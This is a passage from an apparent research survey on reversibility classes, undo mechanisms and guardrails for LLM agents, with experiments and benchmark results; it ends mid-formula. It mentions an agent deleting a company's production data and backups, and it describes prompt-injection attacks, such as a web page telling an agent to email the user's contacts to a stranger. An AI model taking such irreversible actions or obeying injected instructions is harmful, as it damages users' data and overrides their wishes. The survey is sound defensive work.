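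In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. When the agent is a robot, somebody often has to return it to its starting position between attempts. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a second policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do the resetting. The training also produced an estimate of how well a reset would go from each state. When the estimate was too low, the system aborted the attempt before the agent entered a state it could not leave. The method reduced both manual resets and unsafe actions. It resembles a predictive guardrail, but the reset policy has to learn by practising, which no company would allow on its production database.

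*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. The reachability of a state s from the current state s̃ is

R(s̃; s) = max_π E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from s̃ to s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a state that is two certain steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach again has a reachability of 0. As γ approaches 1, the value approaches the highest probability of ever getting there. A relative reachability penalty compares these values with a baseline, such as what they would have been if the agent had done nothing, and penalises the agent for states that have become harder to reach. Moving a letter across a room costs almost nothing on this measure. Burning the only copy costs a lot, because every state in which the letter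 exists becomes unreachable.

Database engineers usually protect a change with a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Transactions are impractical for a chain of steps that runs for days across several companies' systems. For such chains, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write it as

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

where each T is a step that takes effect at once and each C is the step that compensates for it. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁ to C₁ in reverse order. In Chang and Geng's example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there and a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, and pays any cancellation fees. The traveller again has no bookings, but has less money than before, and the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime.

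A saga only has to reach an acceptable state, which is often the best an agent dealing with outside companies can do. An action is then irreversible if the acting party can neither undo its effects nor compensate for them without unacceptable expense or effort.

### Five classes for tool calls

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns these ideas into labels called Reversibility Classes, which a guardrail can look up before a call runs. POLAR, a guardrail with a similar aim, instead searches for a reversing sequence while the agent is running. A label describes a call that succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover malfunctions. It also applies to a particular principal, the person or agent whose permissions and recovery tools determine whether the call can be undone.

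| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no external state | Act |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state that the principal can write back before any outsider sees the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
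| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R1 has the most demanding definition. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the principal must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The deletion of PocketOS's data met the first condition because Railway had an off-site backup. It failed the other two because only Railway could restore the data and the car-rental firms had already opened without their bookings.

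Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes for a different purpose. They want users to be able to change their minds during a run, so they ask how much of the agent's finished work a new instruction would force it to undo. An action is reversible if another action cancels it exactly, compensable if a further action leads to a state that the revised request allows, and irreversible if no such action exists or the cost is prohibitive.

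Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for their harmless class, actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The term and its formula are too broad, because an action is idempotent whenever doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and that includes actions that change something, such as setting a switch to "on". Their classification also has no equivalent of R3, so a recovery that depends on a stranger's goodwill has to count as either compensable or irreversible.

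The two schemes differ most clearly on email. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. A correction is enough when a meeting time has changed, but it can't undo the leak of a customer list. The stricter rule is the safer default for preventing harm, although it requires a person to approve many routine emails.

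Zhai and colleagues also tested an algorithm that lets an agent use these labels when the user changes a request. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. The tools were simulated and correctly labeled from the start, so the experiment shows that accurate labels are useful but doesn't test how to get them.

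They conclude that only different tools, not a better planner, can reduce the cost of compensation. This is true once the action has happened, but a better planner might have avoided the action or delayed it until the user was less likely to object.

### The same tool in different classes

A tool's name is rarely enough to determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi's file-editing tool has a preview option that returns the proposed changes without saving them, so a call with that option is R0. An actual edit to a private file is R1 if the system has confirmed that it saved a copy first. If the copy fails, the call is treated as R4 in their tests and the edit does not run. If the file feeds a public web page, the edit delivers content to outsiders, so by their rules it is R4 even with a good backup.

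Their classifier starts from the broadest effect a tool can have and lowers the class only when the arguments match a rule for a narrower, safer form. It treats an unknown tool as R4. The rules have to describe forms known to be safe, because the absence of an alarming word is weak evidence that a call is safe. For example, a database query that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

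An action's rating can also depend on what happened earlier in the session. Fetching a web page is R0 in a fresh session. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. A fetch looks like a read but can disclose data, because the web address can carry information to whoever runs the site.

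The Model Context Protocol's tool annotations are an easier source of labels. They mark properties such as whether a tool is read-only, destructive or open to the outside world, but they don't specify how to reverse a call. Waghmare and Sufi converted the annotations into classes and compared them with their own registry of 536 tools on 20 servers. The classes differed for 118 (24.5%) of the 481 tools they could compare. No combination of annotations expresses compensation, so all 13 of the compared tools that the registry labels R2 were classed differently. If a guardrail asks a person about calls classed R2 or higher, relying on the annotations would make it skip the question for 20 tools where the registry requires it and ask it for 41 where the registry doesn't.

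### How far the labels can be trusted

These comparisons assume the registry is right, and the evidence for that is weak. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. He gave the first nine ratings himself, one of them on an AI's recommendation, and approved the other 139 in batches after an AI proposed them. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

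Many of the disagreements were between classes with different policies, which makes the match rate of about half more serious. The review included all 31 tools that the registry labels R1, the class in which an agent may act and notify the user afterwards. Sufi kept only one of them at R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Across the whole review, 38 of the 148 tools moved between a class that lets the agent act and one that requires it to ask first. Agreement was much higher at the extremes, where 28 of 34 tools stayed at R0 and 30 of 34 stayed at R4.

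Some of the disagreement comes from a choice in the definitions. If a change to a shared document also sends its followers a notification, the registry classifies the change and ignores the notification. A reviewer who counts the notification as disclosure will choose a higher class. Reviewers can also differ about who can carry out the recovery. Other differences are mistakes. For example, the AI proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

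The review cannot show which set of labels is better, because the reviewer was one of the registry's developers and could see an AI's suggestions. Waghmare and Sufi disclose this and claim no independent agreement. Their classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them. For now, a guardrail that lets R1 calls run without asking should rely on tested recovery for each tool, not on the label.

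### What happened when researchers tried to undo actions

Waghmare and Sufi tested several of their labels by performing an action, trying to undo it, and comparing the result with the earlier state. They also checked whether the recovery damaged anything another person had done in the meantime.

In the file experiment, an agent edits a text file, and a colleague may edit it afterward. The simplest recovery restores the whole file from a saved copy. This worked for all 4 test files when there was no later edit, but when the colleague had changed a different paragraph, it erased the colleague's work in all 4. A more careful procedure restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit. It kept the colleague's work in every case but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

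A three-way merge did better. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to work out who made each change. When the agent and a colleague had edited separate paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in 4 of 4 files. When both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. The four files differ only in their characters and line endings, so each result is closer to one demonstration repeated four times than to a success rate. Still, one example is enough to refute the assumption that restoring a backup is always safe.

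Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, is a harder test because its purpose is to make changes recoverable. The registry labels a commit (a saved set of changes) R1 because a soft reset moves the project back one commit and leaves the files alone. For an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything the researchers measured in 2 of 2 cases. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset lost the markers that record a merge in progress, again in 2 of 2 cases. The files looked right, but a programmer who committed them again would get an ordinary commit with no link to the second line of work.

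The soft reset did worse when a contributor had committed after the agent. It undoes only the latest commit, so it removed the contributor's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file remained on disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest blocked the reset and preserved the contributor's commit.

SQLite, a small database program, gave similar results. In the simple case, deleting a table that an agent had created by mistake restored the database in 2 of 2 tests. If the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, and that table stays behind, empty, after the deletion. R2 allows this kind of harmless residue. But if somebody has added a row to the new table, deleting the table also deletes that row, so the person's work is lost even though the database matches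 its original state exactly.

An agent that overwrites data in SQLite cannot undo the change with the database's rollback command, because the tool commits the change before it returns. The old value can still be recovered if the system saved it first. The researchers used a conditional update, which restores the old value only if the row still contains what the agent wrote. This restored the old value in both cases where nothing else had changed and in both cases where someone had changed another row. When someone had changed the same row, the update did nothing, so the newer value stayed in place.

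An agent that closes a browser tab may destroy an unsaved draft, and the registry labels this action R3. In the browser experiment, Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tab, and tried to recover the text by either reopening the address or using the browser's command to restore a closed tab.

| Draft | Address opened again, all browsers | Tab restored in Chromium or Firefox | Tab restored in Safari |
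|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Empty | Full text | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved for the session | Empty | Full text | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved locally after every edit | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Plain text box, saved locally after the first edit only | First edit | Full text | First edit |
| Rich-text editor, no saving | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The result depends as much on the page as on the browser. Saving locally after every edit preserved the draft by either route in all three browsers, while the rich-text editor, which did not save its contents, lost them in every case. Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile also recovered the locally saved text, but using a separate profile recovered nothing. Safari's different result may come from the test setup, because the researchers operated Safari through its normal windows but ran the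 other two browsers automatically without a display.

A guardrail that receives only the instruction to close a tab therefore can't determine whether closing it is harmless. It would have to check whether the tab contains a draft, what kind of editor holds the draft and where the page saves its text. All of these experiments used small artificial cases chosen to test particular claims, and the colleague always made changes after the agent did, so simultaneous changes weren't tested. The experiments show how recovery can fail, but they don't measure how often it does.

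### Building recovery into the system

NaSh, the experimental shell by Gyawali and colleagues, automatically saves what it needs to undo a command. One established way to make a command undoable is an overlay, which puts the command's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts them. But other programs can't use the new versions until then, and the user can't undo the changes after accepting them. NaSh's proposed "inverse overlay" changes the real files immediately and moves the old versions into the layer. The user can work with the results for weeks and still undo the command, as long as there is disk space for the old versions.

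Undoing a command can still conflict with later work. Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving each file a version number, so that the shell can warn the user if a later command has changed the same file. Version numbers won't catch every conflict, however. If one command installs a software package and the next installs another package that needs it, undoing the first breaks the second, even though the two installations may share no files. The NaSh paper presents a design without measurements, so we don't know how often users would run into such conflicts.

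*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system that copies a file before overwriting or deleting it. By default, the system keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days, and the user can restore one with a command. The agent cannot alter the copies. This protection matters because at PocketOS, the call that deleted the data also made the ordinary backups unavailable.

Fokou states as a principle that no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible. The default settings don't support this, because an agent that changes several hundred files in an afternoon could push the first file's copy out of storage before anyone notices the mistake. Restoring a complete copy could also erase a colleague's later edits, as in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment. Fokou's evaluation measures how many attacks the system blocks, how many harmless actions it stops and how long the checks take, but not recovery.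 He acknowledges that the copies can't reverse sent emails or calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for the irreversible ones.

SagaLLM applies the saga to agents that plan and book together. Its most useful contribution for recovery is a list of what the system must remember to compensate, such as confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and which bookings depend on others. LLM agents lose track of such details in long runs. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, Claude 3.7 rearranged a Thanksgiving dinner after a relative's flight was delayed. Its new plan left the turkey unattended in the oven, although the instructions required somebody to stay at home. SagaLLM stores the constraints outside the conversation and gives them to small checking agents.

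These tests covered planning problems and did not include cancelling real bookings. They support the claim that agents need an external record but do not show that compensation works. A hotel can refuse a cancellation, for example, and a person then has to resolve the saga.

Recovery is easier when one organisation controls everything the agent can change. STRATUS, released in 2025, is a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services. If a repair fails, it returns the service to a safe state and can then try a different one. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. The rollback probably helped, since a failed repair no longer made the next attempt harder, but STRATUS also differs from those agents in other ways.

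Gyawali and colleagues propose that providers supply the undo for services outside the organisation's control. Each function a service offers would come with an "undo stub", a matching function that reverses it as far as the provider allows. A call would return an "undo context" with the conditions for undoing it, such as a deadline. If a travel site calls an airline with a 24-hour deadline and a hotel with a 48-hour one, the site would pass on the 24-hour deadline. Some providers could cancel the service but not refund the payment, and others could offer no undo.

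An undo context would help a guardrail even if nobody ever used the undo, because it would replace a guess about reversibility with a statement from the party that has to carry out the reversal. The guardrail would need the terms before the call, though, and not only in the response. Railway, for instance, could have stated different terms for deleting a volume through the dashboard and through the API. The proposal depends on providers doing extra work for each function.

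### When the agent doesn't know what it has done

Recovery also requires knowing which actions took effect. Suppose an agent charges a customer for a subscription renewal, and the charge goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives an error, and if it tries again, it charges the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with two small open-weight models on 12 workflows. Each trial ran twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. Of the trials where the normal run succeeded, only 46.72% also succeeded when the confirmation was lost.

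Most of the difference came from the services. When a simple rule repeated any failed call up to three times, all 400 trials on five unprotected workflows produced duplicates. A service can prevent this by accepting an idempotency key, a label that identifies a repeated request as the same one. On the three workflows whose services supported such keys, every agent that had succeeded normally also recovered. Sending keys to the other services didn't help, and the average gain over all 12 workflows (10.7 percentage points) was too uncertain to rule out zero. Keeping a log of the agent's own requests barely helped, because the log couldn't show whether the last request had taken effect.

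An automatic rule in the software around the model caused the repetition, so the duplicates are weak evidence about the models' judgment. The models were also far weaker than current ones, although Sah and colleagues report the same gap between normal runs and recovery with commercial models. A saga can fail in the same way. If a step appears to fail, the system compensates only for the earlier steps, so a charge that went through without a confirmation stays on the customer's card.

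Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the conversation and local state so that a user can rewind after a mistake. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the agent did on outside systems, such as a bank or mail server, and leaves the agent with no record of those actions. It also notes that Google's documentation for its own agent framework warns developers about this.

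The agent may then repeat an action it has already completed. Traditional programs are protected against this because they resend exactly the same request, which the service can detect as a duplicate. An LLM often words the request slightly differently or generates a new reference number, so the service treats it as new. In Zheng and colleagues' test with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore produced none. Ten trials with one model can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

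As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call outside the agent. When a restored agent makes an equivalent request, it receives the recorded answer and the action doesn't run again. If the request differs in an important detail, such as the recipient, the system blocks it until someone confirms that a new action is intended. A second model has to decide what counts as equivalent, and they had not yet built or tested this part. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a similar approach in a system called Crab, which gives a restored agent stored responses for the actions it has already completed.

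### What capture can make reversible

Capture means saving the state that an action will change. It works best for data that the acting party controls and outsiders have not seen, such as private files, database rows and settings. Waghmare and Sufi require the operator to declare beforehand what the system will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The system must then confirm the copy before the call runs. Recovery must also protect work done after the copy was saved, by merging changes or stopping when it finds a conflict.

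Restoring a saved copy of a file undoes only the changes to that file. Changing a configuration file might restart a server and disconnect its customers, and restoring the old file does not reconnect them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't lower a call's class because one file was backed up if the call also makes a payment, changes other files, alters access or triggers an automated process. For payments and bookings, the realistic aim is compensation, which depends on the other party's terms. An access setting is easy to restore, but restoring it doesn't undo disclosure. If an agent opens a folder to the public for an hour, anyone who read the files in that hour still knows what was in them.

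A backup cannot undo a disclosure, because other people already know the information. OpenAI quickly closed its model's NanoGPT submission, but other contestants used the idea anyway. A backup also cannot restore lost time, as the rental firms found on the Saturday after PocketOS's deletion.

Delaying an action can help where capture doesn't work. While an email waits in an outbox, no outsider has read it, so deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Zhai and colleagues recommend scheduling irreversible steps as late as possible, and NaSh would postpone external calls to ask about several at once. A delay prevents harm only if a person or a guardrail finds the mistake before it ends.

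If a guardrail confirms that a private file has a copy, it can let an agent delete the file without estimating how likely the deletion is to be a mistake. No similar check exists for sending a file to a stranger, so the guardrail has to judge the file's contents, the recipient and what the user wanted.

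## Tests on recorded runs: judging the proposed action

When no backup can undo an action, a guardrail has to judge the action itself. Developers can write that judgment as fixed rules, derive it from an organisation's policies, or train a model to make it. These guardrails are mostly reactive, and Lin and colleagues describe four of those below that way. Most of the evidence comes from tests on recorded runs, in which people have already labelled each action or run as harmful or harmless.

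### Declared rules and labels

Suppose an agent reads a company's private messages and then proposes to fetch a web page. A guardrail that relies on MCP's tool annotations looks up the fetching tool. If a trusted server marks the tool read-only, Waghmare and Sufi's conversion puts it in R0, the class for calls that change nothing, and the fetch runs. A tool that can change things goes in R4, the irreversible class, if it can also reach outside systems. If it stays inside a closed system, it goes in R3 when it is annotated as destructive and in R1 otherwise. A tool with neither a trusted annotation nor a registry entry defaults to R4.

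The annotations give a tool the same class on every call. Waghmare and Sufi's own classifier also reads the arguments and assigns the class from the first rule that matches. Their session guard also checks what the agent has already done. Here it raises the fetch from R0 to R4 and asks a person, because the agent has read private messages that the web address could leak.

The annotations and the registry differed on 118 tools. The annotated class was higher for 85 of them, which would mostly lead to extra questions, and lower for 33. The most worrying cases are ten tools classed as R4 in the registry but R0 in the annotations. But Sufi's own review matched the registry only about half the time, so the comparison measures how much the choice of labels matters, not how often the annotations are wrong.

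### A replay of 2,158 runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested the session guard by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counting the calls that the guard would have referred to a person. 1,046 runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, and 1,112 came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. For comparison, they replayed the same runs with a read/write rule, which allows reads and refers writes to a person.

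The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 attacked runs, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of those. The session guard flagged that call in all 29 runs, and the read/write rule flagged it in 18. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for confirmation 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times, so on these totals the extra coverage seems to add almost no requests.

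The whole gain depends on treating web reads as possible leaks. All 11 extra calls were in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, and when Waghmare and Sufi treated web fetches as ordinary reads, coverage fell back to 18 of 29. The stricter treatment is reasonable because a web address can carry data out. But an earlier version that put every web visit in R4 also caught all 29 calls, with 1,911 questions in the harmless runs, so tracking the session caught no additional calls and avoided only seven questions.

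The extra questions were also unevenly spread. In the 21 harmless Slack runs, the number of questions rose from 34 to 47, but it fell by four in another set of office tasks, which offset part of the increase in the total. A company whose agents mostly read messages and browse the web would notice the Slack increase much more than the overall rise of 0.5%.

Both rules lead to many questions. The guard flagged 1,904 of 8,761 calls in the harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of about 22%. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. Saving files before changing them hardly helped, because only 15 file changes in the whole collection qualified, and 14 of those were in attacked runs.

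The 29 attacks exclude 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi couldn't tie to a particular call. Of those 18, 11 were in Slack, where the guard made all of its gains. So "29 of 29" is not a detection rate for attacks in general. The runs also come from a single model that is now well behind the best.

### Policies turned into checks

Labels describe tools, but an organisation's rules often depend on who is asking and which data is involved. *GuardAgent* (2024) was an early attempt to check such rules automatically. An LLM reads a safety request, such as a limit on who may open certain medical records, and uses stored examples to plan a check. It then writes and runs code to perform it. GuardAgent judged over 98% of cases correctly on a benchmark of access control for healthcare agents and over 83% on a benchmark of safety rules for web agents.

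Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, start from the policy documents themselves. GPT-4o extracts rules from them, rewrites vague ones until software can check them, and merges duplicates. One rule from the handbook of GitLab, a software company, becomes

(is_confidential_data ∧ ¬is_authorized_user) → ¬delete_data

A rule can forbid the agent from deleting confidential data unless the user has authorised the deletion. Rules can also span several steps, for example by requiring one condition to hold until another becomes true.

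Suppose an agent proposes to delete a customer list. ShieldAgent recognises the action as "delete_data" and retrieves the rules for deletion. It searches the history to find out whether the list is confidential and whether the user authorised the deletion, and records each answer as true or false. A short program then checks whether the deletion would break those rules.

A broken rule doesn't automatically block the call, because some extracted rules are wrong or unimportant. Each rule r has a learned weight θᵣ, and ShieldAgent compares the situation with the action to the same situation without it:

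P = (1/Z) exp(Σ θᵣ · 1[rule r holds])

The call is safe if P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and ε is a threshold the user can adjust. Suppose the deletion rule is the only one that applies and its weight is 2. If the list is confidential and nobody authorised the deletion, P is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, with the deletion and 0.88 without it. The difference is −0.76, so ShieldAgent blocks the call at a threshold of 0. If the user did authorise the deletion, the rule holds with or without the deletion, the difference is 0, and the call runs.

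The formal check relies on ShieldAgent's answers, so it will approve the deletion if ShieldAgent wrongly concludes that the user authorised it. Anthropic found the same weakness in auto mode, where the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred consent.

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent, half of them unsafe. ShieldAgent judged about 91% of the runs correctly and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones as unsafe. GuardAgent judged about 83% correctly and flagged 12.5% of the harmless runs. GPT-4o, when simply given the policy and asked for a verdict, judged about 75% correctly. Asking it about each rule separately raised accuracy to 82%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 7% to about 17%, because one wrong answer was enough to flag a run.

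ShieldAgent's largest advantage was in identifying which rules were broken. It identified 90.1% of them, compared with 31.5% for GPT-4o prompted to give a single verdict. This matters when a guardrail sends an action back for revision, because an agent that isn't told which rule it broke has little basis for choosing what to change.

The test favours guardrails built around written policies. Chen and colleagues made the unsafe runs by attacking the agent until it broke a policy they had extracted, and they gave every guardrail the relevant policy. The results don't show how ShieldAgent would handle a harmful action that no policy covers.

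### WebGuard: rating actions on web pages

A written policy rarely explains what a particular button does. Zheng, Liao and colleagues, in *WebGuard*, trained models to rate the risk of clicks and other actions on real websites. They use three labels:

- SAFE actions have only trivial effects, such as opening a page or typing a review without posting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
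- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, or involve other people, money or the law. Examples are posting a review and deleting an account.

In one example, an agent proposes to click "Sign up" on Avvo, a legal services website. A model without special training identifies a registration form on the page. It reasons that the click would create a permanent account and might accept binding terms, and labels the action HIGH. The agent pauses, and the user can approve, reject or change the action. The model's reasoning about the outcome is a simple form of prediction. The models that Zheng and colleagues trained output only a label, without this reasoning.

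WebGuard's input includes the page, the proposed action and the label definitions, but not the user's task. A sign-up that the user requested therefore gets the same label as one that the agent started by mistake. The software can use the label to decide when to ask the user, but not to determine what the user wanted.

To build the dataset, trained annotators explored 193 websites and labelled 4,939 actions, roughly 1,100 of them as HIGH. They carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise determine its risk, and could correct its label after seeing what the action did. Zheng and colleagues used 1,982 actions for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model that reads screenshots.

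| Test actions | Number | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | HIGH actions labelled HIGH before | HIGH actions labelled HIGH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites also used in training | 495 | 39.0% | 86.7% | 20.2% | 83.2% |
| New websites in familiar domains | 650 | 42.8% | 87.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| New, rarely visited websites | 143 | 26.6% | 84.6% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| New domains (social and entertainment) | 1,669 | 38.3% | 75.2% | 22.3% | 66.8% |

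Training helped in every group, but the model still mislabelled a third of the HIGH actions in domains it was not trained on. A user can reduce the danger by setting the guardrail to ask about LOW actions too, though this means more interruptions. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall too low for payments and legal commitments, because the guardrail would miss one risky action in 20.

The trained model also did better than larger models without special training. In the new domains, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled at most 41% of HIGH actions correctly. Both are much weaker than current models, so this result doesn't show that a guardrail still needs special training. A high score on HIGH actions can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini recognised 78.2% of HIGH actions on familiar websites but only 6.5% of LOW ones, probably because it labelled most LOW actions HIGH.

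Many of the remaining errors were false alarms in which models judged a button by its name. They labelled a click on "Checkout" as HIGH even though it only opened another page and didn't place the order. They made the same mistake with intermediate steps of a US passport application, where nothing takes effect until the agent clicks "Submit". Zheng and colleagues suggest that a world model of websites could correct such errors by predicting what a click would do.

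### Judges that read the history

A judge that also reads the user's request and the earlier steps can check where an action came from. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a model called TS-Guard to do this before each tool call. It judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger. If the agent proposes the email, the correct rating is unsafe, because the call follows the hidden instruction even though the user's request is harmless. If the agent instead proposes to save its summary, the hidden instruction is still in the history, but the call is unrelated to it and should pass.

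Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard on 2,193 calls, deducting a third of the available reward for each wrong answer. They then tested it on recorded calls from AgentDojo, AgentHarm (which tests agents with harmful requests) and Agent Security Bench (ASB, which includes attacks and harmful tools). In the table, controversial calls count as unsafe. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published accuracy, recall and numbers of calls.

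| Source of the calls | Unsafe calls | Safe calls | TS-Guard: unsafe calls flagged | TS-Guard: safe calls flagged | GPT-4o: unsafe calls flagged | GPT-4o: safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 525 | 206 | 97.0% | 46% | 96.2% | 78% |
| ASB | 2,537 | 2,700 | 93.9% | 4% | 60.1% | 29% |
| AgentDojo | 352 | 868 | 89.5% | 7% | 100% | 62% |

GPT-4o flagged every unsafe call in AgentDojo but also most of the safe ones, which shows why detection alone is a poor measure. Mou and colleagues found that many guardrails treat harmless calls as dangerous once the history contains a hostile instruction. Older guardrails for chatbots tended to miss unsafe calls instead. Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged only 1.7% of the unsafe AgentDojo calls.

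On AgentHarm, TS-Guard flagged nearly half of the safe calls. This weakness is easy to miss in its accuracy and recall because only 206 of the calls were safe. TS-Guard may have flagged harmless early steps because the user's request was harmful. If so, some of these false alarms would be welcome, since an agent shouldn't start work on a harmful request. TS-Guard did best on ASB, but more than two thirds of its training calls also came from ASB, although they covered different subject areas from the test calls.

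*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a family of small models from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, judges whole runs. A run counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe. On ATBench, a set of 1,000 synthetic runs of which 497 are unsafe, the four-billion-parameter version flagged 80.3% of the unsafe runs and about 35% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 flagged 87.1% of the unsafe runs and about 40% of the harmless ones. A variant of AgentDoG that also learned to diagnose the risk flagged only about 19% of the harmless runs, but it also caught fewer of the unsafe ones (75.7%).

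A small model can therefore roughly match a much larger one on this task, though ATBench comes from the same line of work as AgentDoG's training data and uses the same risk categories. Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark: the four-billion-parameter version judged 92.2% of runs correctly in R-Judge, an older benchmark, and 72.4% in ATBench. It identified the correct type of failure in 27.5% of ATBench's unsafe runs, which is about twice GPT-5.4's rate but too low to rely on when correcting the agent.

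AgentDoG's scores are also less relevant to prevention than TS-Guard's, because AgentDoG reads a complete run, including what happened after the harmful step, while TS-Guard is given only the proposed call and what came before it. When *AgentDoG 1.5* serves as an online guardrail, it audits the run just before the agent delivers its final response, and by then the agent may already have deleted something. *AgentDoG* (Liu et al., 2026) describes the first version as a reactive monitor and notes that it reads only text. It therefore can't use screenshots, which gave WebGuard's trained models their best results.

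### What would happen after a refusal

The agents in recorded runs never received a refusal, so these tests can show whether a guardrail flags a known bad step but not what the agent would have done next. Waghmare and Sufi's replay, for example, keeps counting questions to the user after the first one, even though the user's answer could have changed every later step.

Mou and colleagues also ran live tests, which show how much the response to a verdict matters. They used TS-Guard in two systems. LlamaFirewall ends the run when it detects a problem, while TS-Flow gives TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and lets it continue. The agent ran on GPT-4o and faced AgentDojo's attacks:

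| System | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| TS-Flow with TS-Guard | 1.16% | 42.78% |

Both systems stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents completed about twice as many tasks when they could continue. LlamaFirewall also filters the agent's input, so ending the run may not explain the whole difference.

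A second experiment kept TS-Flow and changed only how much of TS-Guard's output reached the agent, which this time ran on Qwen2.5-14B. On ASB, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety rating. A recorded-run test that scores only the ratings would miss this difference.

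## Tests on recorded runs: predicting risk over several steps

TS-Guard rates the call an agent is about to make. Guardrails for long-horizon risks instead estimate how likely the whole run is to end in harm, and intervene when the estimate gets too high. Their developers tested most of them on recorded runs and some also on live agents.

### A Markov chain of risk levels

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a run by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and how far its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules turn these values into one of five risk levels. For example, a run is at "elevated" if the agent has read credentials. If the agent then makes a network request that can't be undone, the run moves to "violated" and stays there.

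They treat the levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. To estimate the chances, they counted 2,375 steps in 285 runs of Claude Sonnet on simulated office and technical tasks:

| Current level | Next: safe | Next: mild | Next: elevated | Next: critical | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
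| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

Let vₖ(i) be the probability that a run at level i reaches a violation within k steps, and let Pᵢⱼ be the chance of moving from level i to level j. Then

vₖ(i) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · vₖ₋₁(j)

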